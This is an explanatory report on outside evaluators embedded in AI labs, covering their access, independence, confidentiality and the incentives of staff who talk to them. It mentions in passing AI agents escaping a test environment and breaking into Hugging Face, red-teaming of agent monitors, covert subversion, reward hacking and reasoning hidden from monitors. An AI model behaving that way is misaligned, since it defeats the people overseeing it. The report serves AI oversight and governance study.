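# Embedded evaluators inside AI labs: trust, dual roles and the risks to staff who talk to them

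## What embedded evaluators are and how AI labs came to host them

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two outside researchers worked on OpenAI's premises, one from METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, and the other from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Each had an escort and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. Their task was to find weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision). These details come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, which covered the summary that the two nonprofits published in October. Any engineer who explained the monitoring system to the researchers was talking to someone who would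 later report on how well it worked, to OpenAI and in part to the public.

The two researchers were embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI lab (a company that develops advanced AI models) and has access to its systems or staff, but is employed by an outside body, called an evaluation organisation, and reports outside the lab. This definition does not set a level of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for employee-like access, roughly what a lab employee would have while doing similar risk assessments, or what a senior alignment researcher would have. (Alignment is the work of getting models to do what their developers intend.) An evaluator could in theory have all this access remotely, but the paper concentrates on people physically in the office, who pick up more of the context and can ask staff questions on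 the spot.

Their case for embedding evaluators starts with the internal work that labs now give their most capable models, such as writing code, running experiments and monitoring other models. Whether this is safe depends on permissions, monitoring and working habits, and an outsider who receives only a copy of the model learns little about any of these. One flaw that METR found at Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, depended on a single configuration setting, and METR thought it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator on site can also compare what the lab has told them with what they see. The lab benefits too, because it can show sensitive material in a locked room on its own machines instead of exposing it over the internet. Inspectors have worked on site for years in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

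### How the role differs from its neighbours

Several kinds of people may ask a lab's staff about safety, and staff have reason to care which kind is asking when they decide how frankly to answer.

| Role | Who employs them | Do staff know the role? | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | An evaluation organisation | Yes | The evaluation organisation, the lab and, within agreed limits, the public |
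| Remote tester | An outside organisation | Few staff deal with the tester at all | The lab, and often the public |
| Internal auditor | Usually the lab, sometimes a contractor | Yes | The lab's board |
| Liaison to outsiders | The lab | Yes | The lab's management |
| Whistleblower | The lab | Usually not beforehand | A regulator, a journalist or another recipient of their choice |
| Covert informer | Often the lab, on paper | No | An authority that can act against the people they talk to |

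Until recently, outside assessment mostly meant testing models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones), which check claims about their capabilities and safeguards. A remote tester sends prompts through an interface the lab provides, reads the answers and writes up what the model did, but works on little besides the model. Such a tester has almost no staff confidences to keep, but also misses what engineers might mention in casual conversation, such as that nobody reads the alerts.

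The internal auditor's daily work is the closest to the embedded evaluator's, since both read internal documents and interview staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that gives independent assurance about governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. A lab can outsource some or all of it, so knowing who employs someone isn't enough to tell which role they hold. Where their report goes is a better guide, because an internal auditor can do the whole job without making any of it public.

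Charnock and colleagues also suggest that labs appoint a dedicated liaison, as companies in other industries do, to coordinate an assessment and arrange the evaluators' access and meetings. The liaison works for the lab, so an engineer who talks to an evaluator with the liaison in the room is also talking to the employer.

A whistleblower is an employee who decides, without the employer's permission, to take information to someone such as a regulator or journalist. An embedded evaluator doesn't have to make that decision, because the lab has invited them in and agreed that they will report. The position of an employee who talks to the evaluator is less clear. If the lab has approved both the conversation and its subject, the employee is doing their job. If they also mention something the lab would have preferred to keep internal, they may have moved towards whistleblowing without noticing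 it, and perhaps without whatever legal protection whistleblowers have.

The remaining role is that of the informer, who passes on what colleagues or acquaintances say to an authority that can act against them. A covert informer hides this from the people concerned, whereas everyone around an embedded evaluator can know why the evaluator is there. But staff who know an evaluator's job may still not know what will happen to a particular remark. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators might overhear conversations outside the scope of their review, and that employees may disclose more in informal talk than through documented channels, possibly including concerns they have not raised with management. During such talk, an employee may forget that the listener writes reports. So appointing evaluators openly is probably not enough to keep them from acting as informers, and much depends on how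 they behave in each conversation.

### From testing models to working inside labs

Six organisations recur in the events of 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Redwood Research has joined METR in its work at OpenAI. According to its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo Research focuses on risks from "deceptively aligned" AI systems, which appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates models for safety risks. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture.

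Goodfire is a borderline case. Its people will work inside OpenAI, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings. Although Goodfire intends to publish some of them, it looks closer to a specialist contractor than to an overseer.

METR's history shows how recent the role is. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, the group began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. Under the new name, it made a point of correcting people who thought it was an auditor. It had tested GPT-4 and Claude, but described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it. METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found, and nobody had formally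 committed to considering the results when deciding whether to release a model. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular purpose) and never had access to the version that OpenAI eventually deployed.

METR also worried about giving the labs undeserved credit. It did not want people to believe that it officially oversaw all the labs and would speak up if anything really concerning happened. Around the same time, it listed some forms of outside scrutiny that would take less of its labour than a full evaluation. One example, mentioned only in passing, was an embedded METR employee who would observe a lab's processes. However, METR thought the labs' willingness to share access was a tighter constraint than its own capacity or expertise.

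By January 2025 METR was arguing that tests before public release were an inadequate framework for managing AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before its release. In October 2025 it published an outside review of a report that Anthropic had written on the risk of sabotage by its models. The rest followed quickly:

- In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking in order to expose weaknesses) part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, which Charnock and colleagues count as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.
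- In July and August, after OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, researchers from METR and Redwood investigated on site at OpenAI for six days, a visit that began as two days according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
- On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* recounts.
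- On 18 September Anthropic announced that Faculty would lead a first partnership of this kind.
- Before it signed its November agreements with outside evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly over information they had shared in an outside collaboration on safety, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
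- On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on terms that both Mother Jones and thezvi judged to fall short of Altman's promise.

The three weeks of work on OpenAI's monitoring system overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation but seem to have been a separate engagement. METR published its account of the work on 22 October.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. Staff who meet an evaluator at OpenAI under the November agreements will know that three colleagues have already lost their jobs, and thezvi expects this could make people warier of talking.

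### The path from a remark to a report

Suppose an engineer believes the lab's monitoring misses a class of agent activity but has not told management. Several people would have to pass that belief along before it reached the public through an embedded evaluator.

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describes how, under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, evaluators may speak only with authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. An engineer who is not on that list will probably never speak with the evaluators. Even an engineer on the list may hold back or soften what they know for fear of the consequences. The evaluator's notes don't record this self-censorship, so nobody can tell from the finished report how much of it there was.

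The evaluator has to understand and weigh what the engineer does say. The engineer may be wrong or know only part of the system. The evaluator may mishear the remark, or give it too little weight after months of friendly dealings with the team that built the monitor. This last danger is called capture, where an overseer's judgement drifts towards the interests of the organisation they oversee.

The evaluator will next want to check what they have heard. According to Infobae, Apollo must route any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI, and this can expose the source. When the evaluator asks about a specific gap in a monitor, the lab learns that somebody has mentioned it, and only a handful of people may have known. Working out who supplied anonymous information is called re-identification, and in a small team it may take only a moment. Some security measures could make it easier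 still. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, activity logs and having lawyers review notes before they leave the building. The same records might show a lab whom the evaluator met, and when.

If the concern survives the check, the lab still has some control over whether it is published. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, bar it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless Apollo can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, a statement confirming what Apollo learned informally from staff. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so the public would learn that something was missing but not what the engineer had said.

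OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In the summer's monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, The Straits Times reported. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to keep the final say over what a report concludes and includes, and to indicate whether any redaction is material to its conclusions.

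The engineer is still at risk after publication because the evaluator's notes still exist, and a court may order an organisation to hand over its records (compelled disclosure). Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. They propose that evaluators facing such a demand notify the developer, where the law allows, and seek protective orders for sensitive information. The engineer quoted in the notes would have good reason to want the same warning.

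## Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and what they may see

METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol from outside in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the write-up, as METR (2026) stated in its opening lines. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both promising outsiders much more than that.

### The September promises

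Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked every frontier AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and suggested METR as the sort of organisation that could supply one. The team would check that the company keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment during training as well as in finished models. The checks on commitments matter most to his wider argument that labs should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up, because a lab that slows down will want proof that its competitors are doing the same. He wrote that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

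Anthropic took on this commitment alone, and Amodei called on governments to impose it on the other frontier labs. He cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. But a bank doesn't choose its supervisors and can't make them leave. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic later conceded that the parallel is imperfect.

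Altman answered the same day. He agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* recounts. A few days later OpenAI added some principles. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, lists them: assessors should control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, labs may protect sensitive information, and the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing starts. The requirement to agree on scope fits poorly with Altman's promise of employee-level access, because employees don't usually negotiate a scope before they read a colleague's design document.

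The White House released the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will run internal controls on its models, empower an internal team to check that those controls work, have an independent external auditor or evaluator check this too, and designate an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

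The Accord therefore brought four more companies into a joint promise of outside assessment, but it set a lower standard than Amodei and Altman had. A company could meet the external evaluation commitment with a remote tester, and the evaluator's report goes to the board, with no promise to publish it. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. It leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves.

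All of this is voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the president himself described the approach as corporate "self-policing". A lab can choose its evaluators, narrow their work or decline to renew it. Apart from its contract with them, the main constraint on the lab is public opinion.

### Anthropic: Accenture first, then METR

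Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's Faculty will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic, citing urgency, will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The deal is not exclusive. Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

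Accenture also had other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a multi-year partnership to sell Claude to large organisations, which included a dedicated Accenture business group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. So Faculty's parent company earns money by helping clients adopt the models that Faculty will assess. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some protection that a small evaluator lacks, but the executives who run the Anthropic partnership may still not welcome a damning report.

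METR came next, on quite different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the internal design of the models). Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models).

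Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is here, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- The second tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
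- The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the evaluator that has it.

Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's, which include Accenture's, as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. When it announced the Accenture deal in September, Anthropic had described embedded evaluation as work done with access comparable to an employee's. A month later, Accenture, which Anthropic pays, had less access than METR, which it doesn't pay. This may only mean that METR had a head start, since it had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The arrangement is at least better for independence than the September announcement suggested.

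The METR terms also came out of hard bargaining. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both labs were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, and by 8 October Anthropic's position had softened. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and be open about the limits they place on access.

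### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November gave each of the four organisations a defined subject and access suited to it. The table is based on the terms that thezvi quotes from the announcements. A dash means that neither Mother Jones nor WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, gives a figure.

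| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Team | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Six people | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and records; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | — | — | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records |
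| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI applies late in training | Six weeks | — | Selected models, including unreleased ones; the tests and their results; safety documentation; some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying model internals | — | — | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. It can also reward cheating that nobody notices, which is why METR wants to look there.)

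Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring subversion out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A remote tester could hardly begin to test the first or third. METR may set its own priorities within the run it has been given, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

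But OpenAI set the scope. In a footnote it acknowledged that the scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and in many cases it approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones.

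### Whether this is employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and mostly to those OpenAI had approved in advance. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. An employee under the same limits would find the job hard to do. Reading old messages would also let an evaluator see what engineers told each other before anyone knew an outsider would be asking.

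OpenAI's dismissed researchers made similar complaints. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to employee-like access. Both men have a grievance against the company, but they saw the arrangements firsthand, and the published terms support much of what they say.

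OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. It expects the relationships to deepen, and said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The point about standards is true, and Anthropic made it too in September. It explains why two labs might set different terms, but not why OpenAI's terms fall short of its own promise, because "employee-like" is itself a rough standard. METR spelled out that standard in October, writing that people running independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same codebase and infrastructure access as an employee studying similar questions. By then Anthropic had given six METR staff close to that level of access, with no more standards to guide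 it than OpenAI had.

A more serious objection to the November terms, raised by thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's list. Apollo's third claim, about what models have done inside the company, comes closest. An evaluator assigned to one training run could do excellent work on it and never learn that another team had skipped a required review. Slack access wouldn't fix this unless the scope also changed.

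OpenAI can still close some of the gap. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access to models and information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring, if they can settle the scope. OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. On thezvi's reading, the claim about the Accord is plausible, which shows how much less the Accord requires than the pledge.

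### Protecting trade secrets

The labs are cautious partly for commercial reasons. According to the Reuters investigation, they fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, at a time when both labs hope for stock market valuations in the trillions. This could happen without theft, because an evaluator who has spent months reading one company's training records will still know which methods worked after moving to the next lab.

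The information that would help a rival is often what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Model architecture is an example, because much of today's monitoring relies on models reasoning in text that a monitor can read, and a different architecture could move some of that reasoning out of the text. An evaluator who can't see the architecture has to trust the lab's account of whether this has happened. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture from METR because METR's people may also work for other companies. Anthropic will reportedly generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so, but METR would first have to know enough to ask.

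Each safeguard in use or under discussion costs the evaluator something as well.

Managed devices keep files under the lab's control, but evaluators can't use their own software on them and lose access to the evidence when the engagement ends. If OpenAI disputes a finding a year later, the evaluator may have to ask OpenAI for permission to look at the data again.

Escorts accompanied researchers from METR and Redwood at OpenAI in the summer, and Reuters reports that labs have discussed having employees observe embedded teams as they work. An observer can stop someone from photographing a screen, but also sees which files the evaluator opens and in what order, so the lab can learn what the evaluator is investigating before there are any findings. Few engineers will criticise a system in front of a colleague whose job is to watch the conversation.

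*Vetting* can mean an ordinary background check, which places little burden on the evaluator. A general right to approve team members would also let a lab turn away somebody whose last report was harsh. The lab might never need to refuse anyone, because evaluation organisations would soon work out whom not to propose. A right to refuse people only on stated security grounds would protect secrets about as well as a general right of approval.

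Labs have also considered barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. There are so few evaluation organisations that applying this ban to whole organisations would leave some labs without an experienced evaluator. METR, for example, already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A milder option is to restrict who can see the embedded team's work. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who collaborate with the lab on other projects can't see it. But such restrictions make it harder for evaluators to compare labs, which is one of the few advantages an outsider has over an insider. If a METR employee finds something odd at Anthropic and wants to ask a colleague who has worked at OpenAI whether it is normal there, the restrictions make that conversation difficult or impossible.

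*Cooling-off periods* would extend the restriction beyond the end of the job by making evaluators wait before they join or evaluate a competitor. American law has a similar rule for senior bank examiners, who must wait a year after leaving the regulator before they can work for a bank they oversaw. That rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer, and an AI version could serve both purposes. But it would make evaluators harder to recruit, because research staff often move between labs and evaluation organisations, and hardly anyone would accept a year's ban for a six-week assessment. A ban is easier to justify for longer and deeper engagements.

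### Independence, and an experiment with pollution auditors

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, as quoted by The Straits Times, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluation organisation, and that the organisation should have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

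Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. METR meets all three conditions, going by its own account of its funding, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire is harder to classify because its role is like a contractor's. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down, thezvi notes.

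The conditions quoted here don't prevent a lab from choosing its evaluator or paying it a flat fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, provides unusually good evidence that this matters.

The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the regulator, the four economists randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years. In that group, the economists assigned auditors to factories at random, and each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the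 sites, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other factories stayed under the old system. Technicians took measurements at some of those too, so that the economists could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking better people. Factories responded by cutting their emissions, and most of the cuts came from the factories that had been polluting the most.

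The letter's conditions would probably not have fixed the old system. Even if a factory didn't own its auditor or make the fee depend on the result, it could hire someone else the next year, and every auditor knew it. AI evaluators face the same pressure over access instead of fees. METR takes no fee that a lab could withdraw, but it can't do its work without access, and the lab decides whether to invite it back.

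Still, AI labs couldn't copy Gujarat's design. Random assignment works when there are many auditors who can all do the same job. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier lab, and their expertise differs. SecureBio knows about pathogens, for example, and Goodfire about model internals. A lottery among two or three candidates would change little, and it would take away the vetting that labs rely on to protect their secrets. Such vetting matters less for pollution auditors, who learn almost nothing that a rival factory would pay for.

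The repeat measurements are even harder to transfer. A technician can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but nobody can check a judgement that a model is unlikely to subvert its monitors that way. A second evaluator could repeat part of the first one's analysis, which would at least catch carelessness, but if the two disagreed there might be no way to tell who was right. The economists also introduced their changes together, so their results can't show cleanly how much of the honesty came from the random assignment, the pooled money or the checks. A lab or a government that adopted only one of these should expect less. The auditors in Gujarat also reported to a regulator that could punish a factory, and the Accord has no such body behind it.

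Pooled funding is the easiest part to adopt, because it works with any number of evaluators and Anthropic already says it wants such funding. It would loosen Faculty's financial tie to its client but would not help METR, which has no such tie. Having an outside body appoint evaluators, with the lab able to object only on security grounds, would help METR but would probably require a law. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be one of five principles for AI legislation.

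## What staff tell an evaluator and what they hold back

Much of what an evaluator learns depends on what staff choose to say, regardless of who appoints and pays the evaluator. An engineer can answer every question truthfully and still leave out the problem that worries them most.

### What conversation adds to documents

A lab's documents mostly describe how its systems should work. A monitoring policy might require someone to review every serious alert within a day. It won't mention that the team routinely closes one type of alert unread because it is nearly always a false alarm.

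*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outsider could check whether a lab follows its own safety policy. It lists staff interviews, casual conversations and sitting in on meetings among the sources that show how a lab's controls work day to day. These can reveal "behavioral drift", where practice gradually departs from the written procedure. A reviewer who saw only organisation charts and board minutes would miss the drift and learn little about how seriously staff take safety.

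Staff can also explain which safeguards matter most, so that an evaluator can test those first. An Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the main way the company had defended against reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A written safety plan could list that defence beside several others without showing how heavily the lab depends on it.

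Staff also often know where a system is weak, and Charnock and colleagues suggest using interviews and questionnaires to find out. METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the answers included information about their internal use of AI and their monitoring that wasn't in public documents. But a company can agree on the wording of its answers before sending them. An engineer demonstrating a system at their desk has less opportunity to do that, and the evaluator can ask about anything that looks odd. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. They might not have known what was missing if they had worked only from the files.

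Documents tend to record what a lab decided and leave out who argued against it. Charnock and colleagues propose asking alignment researchers whether they expect current techniques to remain reliable for three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready in time. If half the researchers say no, the evaluator should know that, even if the lab gave a confident answer in its official risk assessment.

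Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may also raise concerns with an evaluator that they have kept from management. This seems plausible, since the evaluator doesn't set anyone's bonus and didn't design the system in question. But the evidence is thin, because the warning rests on Homewood and colleagues, who cite a single work from 2005.

What staff say in conversation can be unreliable evidence. An engineer may be repeating hearsay, or may hope an outsider will settle an internal argument in their favour. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend checking what staff say against documents and direct tests of the systems. Even a mistaken remark can be useful if it leads the evaluator to examine something they would otherwise have missed.

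### How trust forms

An employee who has just met an evaluator has little basis for judging what will happen to a remark, but repeated contact lets them find out. They can start with something harmless, such as a complaint about a slow dashboard, and see whether their manager brings it up. If not, they may say more next time. This is one reason to prefer the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend. An evaluator on a three-week visit may leave just as people are starting to talk, and the next one will have to start over.

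An evaluator's technical competence probably matters as much as friendliness. Engineers are more likely to explain a subtle problem to someone who will understand it and won't exaggerate it in a report. A competent evaluator can also ask precise questions. "What happens to traffic that the monitor can't attribute?" is easier to answer honestly than "Is there anything you're worried about?", because the engineer is explaining a system and doesn't have to volunteer a complaint.

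Staff will notice how the evaluator talks about other people. If an evaluator repeats over lunch something amusing that another team said, everyone at the table learns that their own remarks may be repeated too. Such small indiscretions could damage trust more than a harsh report, which staff expect.

Finally, employees need to see that talking to an evaluator achieves something. An evaluator who stays can follow a problem until the lab fixes it and then test whether the fix still works months later. But visible results can also reveal who talked. If the lab patches a monitor two days after an engineer had coffee with the evaluator, colleagues may guess that the engineer reported the flaw. The evaluator can reduce this risk by waiting to raise the problem alongside several others, but the flaw stays open in the meantime.

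Publication creates a similar conflict. Homewood and colleagues note that keeping a review confidential may make employees and managers less averse to it, and so more open. An embedded evaluator who reports to the public gives up some of that openness, so the report may be less complete than one the lab's board would have received in private.

### When speaking is worth the risk

Trust matters because it changes what an employee expects to happen after speaking. In a simple model, the employee speaks if

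p × V > q × L

where p is the chance that speaking helps, V is the value the employee places on that help, q is the chance that the lab identifies and punishes them, and L is what they would lose.

In an example with invented numbers, an engineer knows about a gap in the lab's monitoring. The engineer would pay $100,000 to see the gap closed and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that telling the evaluator will close it, so speaking is worth $20,000 on average. Punishment would mean losing the job and shares that the engineer doesn't fully own yet, which would cost $1.5 million. The engineer puts the chance of being identified at 4 per cent, and the chance of being punished if identified at 25 per cent. The overall chance of punishment, q, is therefore 1 per cent, and the expected loss is $15,000. This is less than the $20,000 that speaking is worth, so the engineer speaks.

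Now suppose the chance of identification rises by two percentage points to 6 per cent, perhaps because fewer people have met the evaluator and the lab could more easily guess who talked. The expected loss becomes $22,500, which is more than the $20,000 weighed against it, so the engineer says nothing and the evaluator loses a useful source.

| What the engineer considers (invented numbers) | Chance it helps | Chance of identification | Expected gain | Expected loss | Choice |
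|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain warning | 20% | 4% | $20,000 | $15,000 | Speak |
| The same warning when identification is easier | 20% | 6% | $20,000 | $22,500 | Stay silent |
| The same warning to an evaluator known for getting things fixed | 40% | 6% | $40,000 | $22,500 | Speak |
| A vague hint | 10% | 1% | $10,000 | $3,750 | Hint |

The engineer's decision is so sensitive to q because L is fifteen times V. Most of the benefit of closing the gap goes to other people, while the engineer bears the whole loss. If closing the gap were worth $10 million to everyone else, the engineer's silence would on average cost those people $2 million and save the engineer $2,500.

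As the last row of the table shows, a hint leaves the engineer $6,250 better off on average, whereas a plain warning brings only $5,000 even when the chance of identification is 4 per cent. So an engineer who is willing to speak may still prefer only to hint, with something like "you might want to look at coverage". A good evaluator will follow this up, but one who doesn't know the system may write down a bland comment about coverage and move on.

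Staff don't make this calculation explicitly. Some speak out of duty even when the odds are bad, and silence is risky too, since an incident might later reveal who knew about the gap. Employees can only guess at q, so their decisions depend more on their guesses than on the lab's intentions. After October's dismissals, an engineer at OpenAI would probably guess higher than before.

The model is still useful for thinking about who stays silent. Senior engineers with large shareholdings have the most to lose, and they often know the most about the systems. Someone who has already accepted a job elsewhere risks much less. An evaluator may therefore hear too much from people who are leaving and too little from the people who built the monitor, and should allow for this when judging how widespread a concern is.

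### Why staff hold back

Homewood and colleagues group the causes of self-censorship into psychological, organisational and legal ones. They draw mostly on research from outside AI labs, so their list is a better guide to what might make lab staff hold back than to how often that happens.

The first psychological cause of silence is fear of retaliation, from colleagues as well as managers. An evaluator can promise not to tell an engineer's manager who said what, but can't stop the engineer's colleagues from guessing. Employees may also believe that speaking up won't change anything. In the model, this belief lowers p, and it can keep people silent even at a lab that has never punished anyone for speaking up.

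High pay is one organisational cause of silence, because well-paid employees have more to lose. Another is a "code of silence", under which staff agree, openly or tacitly, not to discuss compliance problems. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which groups acted dishonestly when their members shared a reward, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the lab's market value could have the same effect. An engineer whose finding delays a release may cost every colleague money. If the engineer thinks the flaw is minor, V could even be negative.

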